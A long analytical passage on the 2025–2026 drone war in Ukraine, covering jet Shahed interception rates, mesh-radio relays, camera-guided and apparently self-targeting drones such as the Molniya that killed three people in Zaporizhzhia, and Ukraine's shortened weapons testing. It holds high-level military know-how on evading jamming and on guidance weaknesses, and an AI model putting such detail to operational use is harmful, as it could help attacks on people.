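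This is one of the few estimates that covers both sides of the contest, and it comes from people who do the work. It is still a judgement, not a count of dated rounds, and its two figures measure different things. Two or three months is the time between modifications, which fits the antenna dates from 2025. It includes changes that failed or were dropped, such as Russia's use of the Starlink terminal, which then needed no countermeasure. Four to six months is the time it takes to develop a countermeasure that works, and getting it to every air defence unit takes longer. The development time alone is many times the two weeks that Watling gave for countermeasures to first emerge at the front.

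Many Russian changes don't cancel the latest countermeasure, so the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that Ukraine was permanently behind. A better antenna doesn't protect a Geran from a gun crew that can see it, and black paint doesn't protect it from a jammer. Ukraine's defences overlap, so Russia usually has to beat several of them before a large share of its drones gets through. The jet-powered drones came closer to doing that than anything before them, because their speed makes them harder for both guns and interceptors to stop.

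### What the interception rates count

Interception rates are the best available check on the estimate, provided they measure the same thing from month to month, but the data start late. The chart by Harasym and colleagues shows the gap between launches and interceptions widening from June 2026, but it combines all types of drone, so it is hard to tell how badly Ukraine did against jet-powered drones at first.

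Official figures for jet drones begin in late September. Zoria's *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026) reports the earliest. The Ukrainian General Staff published its October rate in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026). 24 Канал's *Досягає 80%* (2026) and Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) report two more General Staff figures. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) gives an Air Force figure.

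| Period | Share of jets stopped | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 27 September | 55% | "Kill rate" | Zoria |
| One day, reported 30 September | 84% | Shot down or jammed | NV |
| Three months to 27 October | Almost 60% | Shot down, jets of the Geran-4 type | 24 Канал |
| October | 66% | "Interception rate" | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| 22–28 November | 77.4% | Shot down | Центр журналистских расследований |

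The 84 percent doesn't belong in the same series as the other four figures because it includes jammed drones and covers a single day. The General Staff said its own rate reached 80 percent in individual attacks but averaged below 60. Judging by the other four figures, the rate seems to have risen from somewhere in the fifties to 77.4 percent within about two months. October's "interception rate" may include some jammed jets, since the General Staff credited electronic warfare units among others, whereas the November figure covers only jets that Ukraine shot down. If so, the improvement was larger than it looks.

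These are the Ukrainian military's counts of its own successes, and outsiders can't check them. Weather or the choice of targets could also move a single week's rate by several points. Хартия'97's *Генштаб ВСУ раскрыл, какой процент российских дронов обезврежен за неделю* (2026) reports that about 82 percent of more than 1,750 drones were neutralised the following week, but it doesn't separate jet drones from the rest.

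Propeller-driven drones are still much easier to stop. Ukraine stopped 89 percent of conventional Shaheds in October. In the week of 22–28 November it stopped 91 percent of all non-jet drones, a group that also included Gerberas and Parodiya decoys. Almost six in ten drones that week were jets. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, calculated that Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jets and failed to neutralise only about 70 other drones.

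The number of jets getting past Ukraine's defences has fallen by less than the interception rates suggest. October's totals imply that about 3,900 of the 6,473 Shahed-type drones were jets and that Ukraine missed some 1,300 of them, or roughly 300 a week. In a week in late November it missed 255. Ukraine had become much better at shooting jets down, but Russia was launching around a quarter more of them per week than in October.

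Whether this fits the four-to-six-month estimate depends on the starting date. Russia began using jets in large numbers in July 2026, and by late November, between four and five months later, Ukraine was stopping more than three-quarters of them, which fits the estimate well. But countermeasure time is measured from the first encounter, and the Geran-3 had been in use since June 2025. Counted from then, Ukraine needed about 17 months, and its defence against jets was still not as good as its defence against propeller drones. I find the second count more informative because a defender can prepare for a weapon while it is still rare.

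Ukraine also relied heavily on weapons it already had. On 27 October the General Staff said fighter aircraft were contributing substantially, naming the F-16, Mirage and MiG-29, and called for more short-range defences because guided missiles were scarce. New interceptors were still being tested. Katola (2026), in *From laser to F-16 cannon*, counted six methods that Ukraine showed in 13 days of November. One was a laser, which a presidential adviser said was not ready for mass production. The lawmaker Mukhina quoted wanted missiles as well as interceptors, because he thought the newest Russian drone might reach 1,000 km/h. His estimate is about twice the speed CSIS gives for the Geran-4.

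### Steering by mesh radio

An interception rate also doesn't measure how much harm the remaining drones can do, which depends partly on whether operators can steer them. Early Gerans could not receive instructions after launch. A direct radio link doesn't reach far enough, so in the summer of 2025 Russia began fitting drones with mesh radios, which let them relay signals for one another. The relay chain runs from ground stations near the front, or along Ukraine's borders with Russia and Belarus, deep into Ukraine. It carries commands to the drones and live video back to the operators.

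In *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026), Michael Bohnert, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, compared the network to several lines of people passing buckets of water to a fire, with buckets able to cross between lines. If a jammer blocks one link, the signal can take another route. Bohnert called it 15-year-old consumer technology and said the hard part was making it work over long distances while everything moves.

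On 29 September 2026 Russia released video of a strike on a business centre in Kyiv. According to Beskrestnov, a Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled nearly three kilometres above it, relaying the signal and filming. The video link kept working even though Ukraine had jammers throughout the city.

Moroziuk describes mesh radio as a replacement for Starlink after SpaceX blocked unauthorised Russian terminals in early February 2026. According to CSIS's dates, Russia had started fitting mesh radios to Geran drones about half a year before the block, and every Geran series had them by early 2026. The block may have made Russia depend on mesh radios more, but they were already in production.

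The network works only if enough drones are flying close enough together, so shooting down relays should weaken it. Accounts of the December 2026 strikes on Kyiv mention software that steers by camera, which would make drones less dependent on the network during the final approach. Mesh radio has made the Geran less autonomous. In 2022 nobody could change its target after launch, but now an operator can watch its video and redirect it.

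### Ukraine's drones over Russia

RUSI's research allows a rough comparison between Russian and Ukrainian long-range attacks. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans estimate that 8 to 10 percent of Russian drones get through. A separate RUSI study, which drew on interviews with Ukrainian officers, found that about 10 drones from a Ukrainian salvo of 100 to 150, or 7 to 10 percent, typically reach a well-defended Russian site, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

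The two figures are similar partly because of what the studies happened to count. The Ukrainian figure applies only to heavily defended sites, and Russia has too many potential targets over too large an area to defend them all. Ukraine has become better at finding the undefended ones, especially those where a small fire would spread. The Russian figure predates the surge in jets, since Kaushal and Cranny-Evans finished their research in June 2026. Ukraine failed to intercept about a third of the jets in October, although some of those may have crashed or missed.

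Russian defences have also adapted to faster weapons. According to Ukrainian military data in the RUSI study, nearly 70 percent of guided rockets from launchers such as HIMARS hit their targets in 2022, compared with around 30 percent in 2023–24 and often about 8 percent in 2025. Interception and jamming both contributed to the decline, and Ukrainian officers also had trouble getting exact coordinates for their targets. The decline was still slower than that of Excalibur shells, which lost most of their accuracy within months. Russia also often intercepted more than half of the Storm Shadow missiles and other expensive weapons.

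These defences are hard to keep supplied. The RUSI researchers found that Russia was firing surface-to-air missiles faster than it could make them, particularly those for its short-range systems. In one case, Russian crews had to modify launchers to take outdated naval missiles.

Attackers are paying more too. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found that Russia's drones became steadily more expensive as Russia tried to get them past guns, jammers and interceptors. They expect future Gerans to become more like cheap cruise missiles, even if that means building fewer. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said in September 2026 that internal Russian documents showed planned 2027 spending on jet drones and similar weapons, and Zoria put the amount at $12 billion.

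Russia's attack planning has not sped up along with the drones. Attacks still come in waves with gaps of four to eight days, much as before, but each wave now lasts longer. The average number of drone strikes following each missile strike in the same area rose from 3.6 in 2024 to seven by 2026. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think Russia's experience of organising long attacks may outlast any particular drone.

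## Drones that recognise and follow targets

Mesh radio let people steer Russia's long-range drones again. On many other drones, software has taken over parts of the operator's job. News reports call all drones with such software "AI drones", but the label covers at least five tasks, and a drone that does one of them may do none of the others.

| Job | What the software does | What a person still does |
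|---|---|---|
| Holding a target | Keeps track of an object in the camera picture | Picks the object and flies the drone |
| Flying the last few hundred metres | Steers to the object, even if the radio link fails | Picks the object |
| Navigating without satellites | Works out the drone's position from pictures of the ground | Sets the route and the destination |
| Proposing targets | Marks objects that look like enemy equipment | Decides which of them to attack, if any |
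| Selecting targets | Finds and attacks an object of a type it has learned | Chooses the area and the types of object |

Only a drone that selects its own targets is an autonomous weapon.

### Following what a person has picked

Since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, gunners have locked the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile, onto a vehicle and let it follow the target by itself. Much later, small, cheap drones gained the same ability to follow a target chosen by a person, mainly so that they could finish an attack after jamming cut the pilot's link.

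Nobody seems to have documented the first time a small drone recognised and followed a target in Ukraine, but the feature was in regular use by 2026. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* gave the example of Ukraine's TFL-1 system, in which a person chooses the target and the drone carries on if its link to the operator fails. In March, soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade had described a similar drone, the Bumblebee, from a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to LB.ua's interview with Maksym Savanevskyi (2026), the Bumblebee can recognise a target from a stored library, lock on and fly in, with or without a pilot.

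*NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026), published in August by Meduza, a Russian news outlet in exile, reported that machine vision was still used at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen.

The best-known estimate of how much this helps comes from Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS study of the Geran. In a 2025 CSIS report, she estimated that 10 to 20 percent of drones hit their targets without such software and about 70 to 80 percent do with it. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs almost seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. If she is right, the software lets a unit do the same damage with about a fifth of the drones.

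That would be an enormous gain, but her figures are an estimate, not the result of a trial in which the same crews flew both kinds of drone against the same targets. Units with the newest drones may also have the best pilots. The figures date from early in the software's life, and the Excalibur shell's hit rate was also high at first. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure since Russian troops had time to adapt.

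### Finding the way and finding targets

Jamming also led to long-range drones that navigate by camera. A drone can find its position by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so it doesn't need a satellite signal. Tomahawk cruise missiles did this in the 1991 Gulf War, and cheap computers later made it possible in cheap drones. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that navigated this way through jamming, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026).

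The V2U's computer was a Jetson Orin, a module costing a few hundred dollars that the American chip company Nvidia designed for robots. Ukrainian investigators have found the module in four families of Russian weapons, according to DroneXL, a trade news site. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the module in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. Ukrainian intelligence found one in a new cruise missile, and that module dated from March 2025, well after Western governments had restricted such exports. The module can run many kinds of program, so finding one in a weapon doesn't show that the weapon navigates by camera, let alone that it picks its own targets.

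In UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS*, Ukrainian experts describe drones that navigate without satellites as a growing threat. No hit rates for them seem to be public. The share of Gerans that Ukraine has stopped by jamming gives a rough idea of how much the method could help, since drones that did not rely on satellites would have escaped much of that jamming. But camera navigation works badly over open water, where there is little to compare with the stored pictures, and when the ground no longer matches them, for example after heavy snow.

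Software that proposes targets usually runs on computers far from the drone. Ukrainian soldiers can follow the Delta map on their phones, and the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told a Senate committee it was "absolutely incredible", according to Radio Svoboda, Radio Free Europe's Russian service. By 2025 Ukraine's Defence Ministry also had software called Avengers that picked out enemy vehicles in drone video. A soldier still decides whether to attack. The software speeds up the search for targets, which a hit rate wouldn't measure.

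### Software that selects

Reports of drones choosing their own targets go back to 2021, when a United Nations panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The panel wrote that such weapons could attack without any link to an operator, but it did not establish that these drones had done so. In October 2023, the Ukrainian company behind the Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that the drone had already made attacks without human oversight, on a small scale. Nobody outside the company confirmed this.

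The evidence for 2026 is better. Russia tested self-targeting on the V2U for several months, though a person still picked the objective on some flights. Then, in May, it began flying AI-guided versions of the Molniya, which is cheap and built in large numbers, unlike the specialised V2U. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said in July that Ukrainian forces were also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. As of late August, Meduza knew of no deaths from attacks in those tests.

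Beskrestnov, who advises the Ukrainian government on technology, conceded in September that Russia was ahead. According to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, he named the V2U and the new Molniya as autonomous drones and said Ukraine was not yet using the technology on a large scale. RT had an obvious reason to publicise this, and Beskrestnov may also have been arguing for more funding. Still, his view fits the wreckage that Ukrainian investigators had found by then.

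Both armies were still far from fielding fleets of such drones. Amy McAuliffe, a specialist in weapons technology, wrote that month in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that they did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating within a few years.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city about 14 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had been selecting its own target. Meduza, DroneXL and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) all draw on that article, so their agreement adds little evidence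 for the claim.

Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people and of other Molniyas that had hit the city. They found cameras and Nvidia modules, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on the module was unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain pictures it used for navigation and its object-recognition code, which showed what kinds of target the developers had trained it to attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also stresses that this code was readable.

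Outsiders have checked part of this. Ukrainian officials showed the newspaper's reporters two AI-equipped drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the article, so the public has only the Ukrainian investigators' account of that drone.

The claim that no operator was involved also comes from them and the city's air defence commanders. Bondar, the CSIS analyst, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. The evidence that no operator was involved is strong. The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. An operator who steers by camera needs a live picture, sent back by radio or cable. Russia has flown Molniyas on fibre-optic cable since 2025, and those send no radio signals either,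 but a cable drone carries a reel, and none of the three accounts mentions one.

It is less certain what the software was doing. The recognition code shows that it could look for particular objects, but not which object, if any, it had found when the drone crashed. This code is better evidence than the presence of a Jetson. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to preset coordinates would have no use for a Jetson, but it also reports that the V2U used the same module to navigate.

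The investigators think operators sent the drone to the petrol station and left the software to pick the exact object there, most likely a propane tank. Before reaching a target, the drone failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded beside people sheltering there. A drone merely flying to coordinates could have crashed in the same place.

If the investigators are right, the people died because of a flying error, not because the software selected them, while the drone was heading for a civilian site that a person had chosen. The drone would still meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, since nobody would have chosen the final target, but the software chose only between objects at a single petrol station. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described it more modestly as a preprogrammed tool, which its developers had trained in simulation to hunt specific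 objects. Headlines went much further. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) dropped the qualifications in Bondar's claim, which covers only Russian drones and civilian deaths.

The strike was one of many. Regina Kharchenko, the acting mayor, told CNN that Russian drones had hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people. It isn't known how many of those drones used software to pick their targets. Local air defence officials said the autonomous tests had concentrated on fuel pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices, and that they didn't know why. Pumps and tanks may be convenient to train on because they stay still and look much the same from one station to the next, but this is only a guess.

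### Daytime jet drones over Kyiv

On 2 December 2026 a jet-powered drone hit a car park beside Kyiv's National Opera. It burned more than ten cars, blew in windows and doors during a ballet rehearsal and damaged the German embassy across the road. The next day another hit the roof of a shopping centre in the Obolon district and killed at least four people. A third killed one person in a block of flats on the edge of the city.

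The *Financial Times* reported on 3 December that Russia was increasingly attacking Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets, to get around Ukrainian jamming, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site Vlasti.net. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, also attributes the 2 December strike to drones with autonomous guidance, citing an investigation by the Ukrainian technology outlet AIN and the intelligence firm Molfar. She writes that Russia began developing such systems in 2023 and that they run on cheap computers anyone can buy.

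Neither the Vlasti.net summary nor Kryzhanivska's newsletter mentions investigators recovering a computer, a camera or code from the drones used on those two days. The Kyiv case therefore lacks the physical evidence that makes the Zaporizhzhia case persuasive. It depends on how these drones behaved and on what officials and analysts say about Russian drones in general.

Even the officials do not say that no operator was involved. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelenskyy, said that after jamming takes effect, a drone on the standard program keeps looking for a target "as long as it has fuel", while a drone on another program strikes wherever it is. In Stanovych (2026), *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*, he adds that electronic warfare can neither shoot these drones down nor redirect them. On his account, software takes over when the drone's earlier guidance has failed,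 so an operator could have steered it for most of its flight, or it could have followed a preset route.

A person may also have steered some of these drones all the way to the target. The mesh network that Moroziuk describes carries live video from deep inside Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Russia May Be Running Secret Mesh Relays Inside Kyiv* reports that in October Beskrestnov thought Russia might have one to three hidden relays in the city. If operators could watch the September strike on the Kyiv business centre through a second drone, they could probably do the same in December.

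The places the drones hit don't settle the matter either. Rob Lee, a military analyst at the US-based Foreign Policy Research Institute, sees the strikes on central Kyiv as a sign that Moscow has become more willing to take risks. Russia had rarely attacked the government and diplomatic quarter by day until early September, when a drone hit a building of Ukraine's security service 300 metres from the Opera. His reading implies that people chose the area, but a car park is an odd target for an operator with a live picture. That hit looks more like the result of jamming, or a near miss on something else. Interceptions also make it harder to infer the intended targets from the damage, since falling debris probably caused the recent damage to the British ambassador's residence.

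### Cities as a testing range

Some analysts believe Russia is attacking cities partly to improve the software. Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst whom Kryzhanivska quotes, wrote that Russia was using Kyiv as an instrumented testing range to calibrate camera guidance. He counted 60 to 65 jet drones sent against the city in daylight within 48 hours. He also wrote that videos residents post online help Russia see where its drones landed and what they damaged. Kryzhanivska adds that jet drones are more effective at night, so Russia must have some reason to send them by day.

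Luzghin claims that learning is one of Russia's reasons for the daytime raids. Daylight does help an ordinary camera, and any drone that sends back video gives its developers material to work with. But Russia would learn something from almost any strike, and there are simpler reasons to attack by day.

The raids began in late August with five days of continuous attacks on Kyiv. In NV's *Air Force reveals motives behind non-stop, two-day drone onslaught on Kyiv* (2026), the Ukrainian Air Force's head of communications, Yuriy Ihnat, said Russia wanted to destroy commercial infrastructure and exhaust civilians. Meduza's *Russia is wearing down Kyiv’s air defenses with near-daily drone attacks* (2026) stresses that the attacks strain the defences and bring normal life to a standstill. Strikes from 22 to 28 September killed 13 people in Kyiv and injured more than 160. Oleksii Melnyk of the Razumkov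 Centre, a Ukrainian think tank, thinks Moscow turned on cities and civilians after failing to advance at the front. A government with any of these aims would attack by day even if its software never improved.

The testing claim is stronger for Zaporizhzhia. Three days before the fatal strike there, Beskrestnov reported that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian facility, and wrote that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. Ukrainian officials say the tests began in May. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. He is inferring Russia's intentions from the attacks, but he and his colleagues can draw on months of similar drones, a short list of repeated target types and readable code.

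Similar evidence from Kyiv would make Luzghin's claim much more convincing. For example, investigators could find successive versions of the same program in drones from different weeks, or show that hits had become more accurate while the jamming stayed the same. Neither Kryzhanivska's report of his argument nor the summary of the Financial Times article includes such evidence, so for now the claim about Kyiv remains plausible but unproven.

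### How camera guidance goes wrong

The best-documented error happened in Zaporizhzhia, where a drone could not get past a building. A program that recognises a propane tank may still be unable to avoid a wall. An FPV pilot with clear video would have seen the building, though one whose video had broken up might have hit it too.

Poor contrast is a more common problem. The Council on Foreign Relations found that Ukrainian troops increasingly advance and bring up supplies at night, in bad weather or under trees, conditions in which Russian drones are least able to distinguish targets from shadows. This hides troops from human operators as well as software. Thermal cameras help, as they did in the fog around Pokrovsk, but their images show less detail than daylight images, and software that recognises objects by shape needs that detail.

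Decoys exploit the same dependence on appearance. Savanevskyi, who handles communications for The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that develops AI guidance, told LB.ua that a good mock-up of a vehicle can mislead a program for the same reason it misleads a person watching video. But the person may remember that the vehicle was in the same spot yesterday, or wonder why it has left no tracks. There seem to be no public figures on how often decoys divert camera-guided drones.

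Misidentification is the most serious and least measured error. According to RT, Beskrestnov said that Russian software can recognise a soldier by his weapon. If it relies on the weapon, it might mistake a man carrying a long tool for a soldier, or fail to recognise a soldier who had put down his rifle to surrender. Beskrestnov gave no error rate, and neither army has published one.

An error rate measured at the front would also be a poor guide to a drone's accuracy in a city. Suppose a program correctly marks 95 out of 100 army trucks as targets and wrongly marks one civilian vehicle in 100. On a road where almost all the traffic is military, almost every vehicle it marks is a genuine target. In a city where 10 vehicles in every 1,000 are army trucks, the same program would mark nine or ten army trucks and about ten civilian vehicles, so roughly half its targets would be civilian. A drone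 that loses its signal over Kyiv and keeps searching until it runs out of fuel is searching in similar traffic.

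## How Ukraine tests and approves new weapons

Trials before a weapon goes into use can catch errors like these. Ukraine has dropped or shortened many of the trials it required before 2022, because a drone that spends two years in trials may be useless when it reaches the front. Manufacturers and front-line units now do much of the checking that state commissions used to do.

CSIS's *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology* gives the most detailed account of the change. Kateryna Bondar based it on interviews and her years advising the Ukrainian government. Her figures are estimates of typical times, and the later ones describe the system around the start of 2025.

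| Stage | Before 2022 | About early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the army needs | 3–6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Designing and building a prototype | 3–20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1–2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for drones and jammers |
| Agreeing a contract | 6–12 months | 1–6 months |
| Making and delivering | 2–5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

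The old stages took about seven to 28 years in total, and the new ones take about six months to two and a half years. Testing and approval made up only one or two years of the old total, so Ukraine could have kept every old check and still saved most of the time. But a new drone would then have needed at least about a year and a half, and few front-line drones stay useful that long.

The old system was slow because it worked badly, not because it tested weapons carefully, so almost any working system would look fast by comparison. Oleksiy Reznikov, then the defence minister, said in 2021 that Ukraine had met only 13 percent of the General Staff's requests for new or upgraded equipment between 2014 and 2020. About a fifth of the research projects running in 2020 had been going for 20 years or more, and officials told CSIS that such projects were often little more than a cover for corruption.

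### How a drone reaches a unit

A new drone now usually starts with a private company. Ukraine launched Brave1 in 2023 to bring start-ups, engineers and military units together, according to Chatham House's *What Ukraine can teach Europe and the world about innovation* (2025). Brave1 runs hackathons and competitions where companies learn what soldiers need, and also funds weapons.

A company with a working drone applies for approval through the Defence Ministry. The General Staff's directorate for unmanned systems runs whatever tests it considers necessary and issues the approval itself. For most other weapons, the manufacturer sends five documents to a ministry commission. The official time limit fell from 20 days to 10 in 2024, though an approval could still take three months. An approved weapon gets a NATO stock number, which makes it a standard item that the army can order.

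The ministry buys many drones centrally, and units can buy their own from a list that their commander approves. In December 2024 the government allowed direct transfers from the state budget to units for drones and set aside $650 million for the next 11 months. Local councils can pay for drones too. CSIS's *How and Why Ukraine’s Military Is Going Digital* describes these routes as a parallel system that moved purchases into formal channels and away from volunteers.

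Soldiers can report problems to drone manufacturers quickly. Manufacturers print QR codes on their drones that soldiers can scan to reach the support team, according to the Modern War Institute at the US military academy. Soldiers often make changes themselves without waiting for the manufacturer. Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–20, writes in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that in most Ukrainian units the people who fly drones also help to modify them, and that successful changes spread through messaging apps and personal contacts.

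A software change can skip formal testing and approval almost entirely. *Speed and Risk* (Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler, 2026), a study based partly on visits to Ukrainian units, describes how small teams of programmers rewrote open-source software to protect a drone's control link from jamming. The software ran on commercial parts that soldiers already had. When it came into wide use in spring 2024, Russian jammers brought down fewer drones, and the Russians had to start jamming the video link instead. The study doesn't mention any official testing of the software before units flew with it.

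### The checks that went

Before 2022, a weapon went through factory tests, then state trials in which a military commission compared it with the army's requirements, and finally adoption by the army. A new weapon now needs only the last step, an approval for wartime use. The remaining tests compare the weapon with its manufacturer's own documents, so a drone can pass by doing what its maker says it does, even if the army would have asked for something else. Units that choose their own drones partly correct for this, since they are unlikely to reorder one that proved useless.

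The army also used to station representatives in factories to monitor quality and costs, but this is no longer common with private manufacturers. Corruption and bureaucracy often made these inspections ineffective, so the loss may be smaller than it sounds. However, buyers now depend on the manufacturer's guarantee and on soldiers noticing faults.

Officials still look closely at prices. A company selling drones must provide detailed cost calculations and an outside valuation, and the state caps its profit at 25 percent of production costs. These checks make sense given the corruption of the old system, but they can require a manufacturer to document a drone's cost more thoroughly than its failure rate.

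These approvals are valid only in wartime. Officials expect every weapon to go through the full procedure once the fighting ends. The queue would be long, since the ministry approved 413 drone systems in the first half of 2026 alone, many of which will be obsolete by the time the war ends.

Equipment outside the priority categories can still wait a long time for approval. Lyuba Shipovich, who runs Dignitas Ukraine, a non-profit that supplies the army with technology, said her group invented a mobile drone repair workshop in early 2023 and needed nine months to get it certified, even though it had written the certification criteria itself (*Ever-faster weapon cycles*, The Strategist, Australian Strategic Policy Institute, 2025).

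According to the same article, new technology stayed in service for about seven months in 2022 before something replaced it, and for four to six weeks in early 2025. These figures are the clearest published sign of a shortening cycle, but the article gives no source for them, and the 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with the "several months" that Berlinska cited in September 2026.

### Testing in combat

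For most of the war, Ukraine tested new weapons in combat without rules. The Ministry of Defense had no procedure for buying a product just to try it out, so companies and volunteers got new devices to units however they could. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency called this arrival of new products "unsystematic and uncontrolled" (NACP, *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism*, 2026).

On 10 April 2026, the government set rules for testing new products in combat, in Resolution 489. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the law firm Asters, summarises them. The ministry collects descriptions of problems at the front and of products that might solve them. It can then buy a limited number of a product, even one without a stock number, and give them to chosen units to use against the enemy. A report then covers whether the product did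 what its maker claimed, whether it solved the problem and whether the army should adopt it. Video, log files and intercepted Russian radio traffic can all serve as evidence. If the product needs a stock number, it gets one at the end of the process.

Weapons are therefore used in combat before formal approval, rather than after it as in the past. Yet the resolution makes Ukraine's system more orderly, because a written report replaces word of mouth and the ministry can compare results from different units. The anti-corruption agency found that the draft did not say how officials should decide that a product was worth buying. The ministry accepted the agency's recommendation before the government adopted the rules.

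The report's quality depends on the evidence a unit collects while fighting. A crew can easily attach video of a drone hitting a vehicle, but a drone that crashes on the way to its target leaves much less evidence, and the crew may have no time to find out why it failed. Because these trials record successes more easily than failures, they tend to make a weapon look more reliable than it is.

### What the speed has cost

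Nobody seems to publish the share of Ukrainian drones that arrive defective or the number of accidents involving them. The evidence consists of reports from particular units. Two years earlier, operators told Schwennesen and colleagues about significant failure rates in 3D-printed parts, which workshops had made because imported ones were hard to get. The problem eased as supply improved. Ukraine's early fibre-optic drones failed in much the same way after a shortage led to improvised parts, and soldiers found the faults.

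Long testing doesn't guarantee a reliable weapon either. Units near Kramatorsk told Schwennesen and colleagues that the Switchblade, an American attack drone, was "not up to the job". The Excalibur shell had gone through the full American testing system before Russian jamming ruined its accuracy. A fair comparison would look at the failures of quickly approved and slowly approved weapons under the same jamming, but nobody seems to have made one.

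Incompatible equipment is a longer-lasting problem. By 2025, according to The Strategist, the freedom that had helped units and volunteers get around bureaucracy had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems". When hundreds of companies sell to units that each choose their own equipment, neighbouring units may have different control stations, spare parts and software. A pilot who moves between them has to relearn the equipment, and the units can't easily borrow from each other. New radio and video equipment helps crews avoid jamming, but Schwennesen and colleagues found that it also takes them more work to configure and integrate.

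Friendly jamming is partly a result of the same freedom. A jammer affects every drone on its frequency, including friendly ones. Operators told the researchers that turning off their jammers to let another unit's drones pass exposed them to Russian attack. Coordination would reduce the problem, but each unit must know which frequencies its neighbours use, and this becomes harder as units buy different radios and change them often. Some units now use equipment that intercepts the video from Russian drones, which shows them what the enemy sees without disrupting anyone's signal.

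Losses to friendly jamming would be hard to count even if the army wanted to publish them, because operators often couldn't tell why a drone was behaving badly. A pilot's video may break up because of a Russian jammer, a Ukrainian one or a faulty part, and if the drone crashes behind Russian lines, nobody will recover it to find out.

The law of war adds another problem, because armies are supposed to review new weapons to make sure soldiers can use them lawfully. Schwennesen and colleagues found that Ukrainian units often use systems before such reviews are complete, or after changes that the reviewers never saw. If a modified drone then hits the wrong target, the fault could lie with the company that designed it, the technician who altered it, the operator or the commander. The researchers accept that a country fighting for survival can reasonably take risks that others shouldn't, and conclude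 that speed moves risk from development to the people using the weapon. That seems right for defects and jamming, where the soldiers who gain from the speed also bear most of the danger. It fits less well when a drone misidentifies its target, because the person harmed may be a civilian.

### Russia's more centralised route

Zagorodnyuk describes the Russian state as steering, producing and scaling up new weapons, while Ukraine relies on hundreds of firms and volunteer groups. Schwennesen and colleagues infer from captured equipment and intercepted communications that Russia adapts markedly more slowly than Ukraine, but that its industry then produces the successful changes in far greater numbers. A Ukrainian engineer told them that the Russians "will just send ten more drones to finish the job".

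Encrypted radio links are a good example of a Russian delay. Aleksandr Barashkov, a Russian developer, saw the need for them in 2023, before the Ukrainian software came into wide use. His company built one that worked well in Kursk, but he says the army's procurement officials mocked it at first. The army kept buying mass-produced drones with badly configured civilian radios, and Ukrainians learned to disable the drones by imitating their signals.

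By contrast, once Russia had settled on fibre-optic drones, it equipped its forces with them faster than Ukraine could. The two cases suggest that a centralised system is slow to recognise ideas from outside but quick to scale up those that officials have accepted. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition was in "the ability to produce more".

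*Speed and Risk* has uneven evidence on the two countries, however. Its researchers visited Ukrainian workshops and talked to Ukrainian crews, but they knew the Russian side mainly through its equipment and public statements. The paper also gives six months as the average length of Ukraine's innovation loop, a figure it credits to the head of one company that makes naval drones. It also cites the founder of a large FPV maker, who says Ukrainian firms update their products weekly. The two figures cover different products and probably different kinds of change. No comparable set of stage lengths seems to exist for Russia.

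The Russian and Ukrainian systems are becoming more alike. Dmitry Rogozin, who leads a Russian brigade that tests new technology, has called for direct links between front-line units, engineers and factories. Russia is also trying to copy Ukraine's practice of giving drone crews points for kills, which also shows commanders which units are effective. Ukraine's April resolution, meanwhile, gives its ministry more say over which new products reach which units.

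### Battlefield data for training AI

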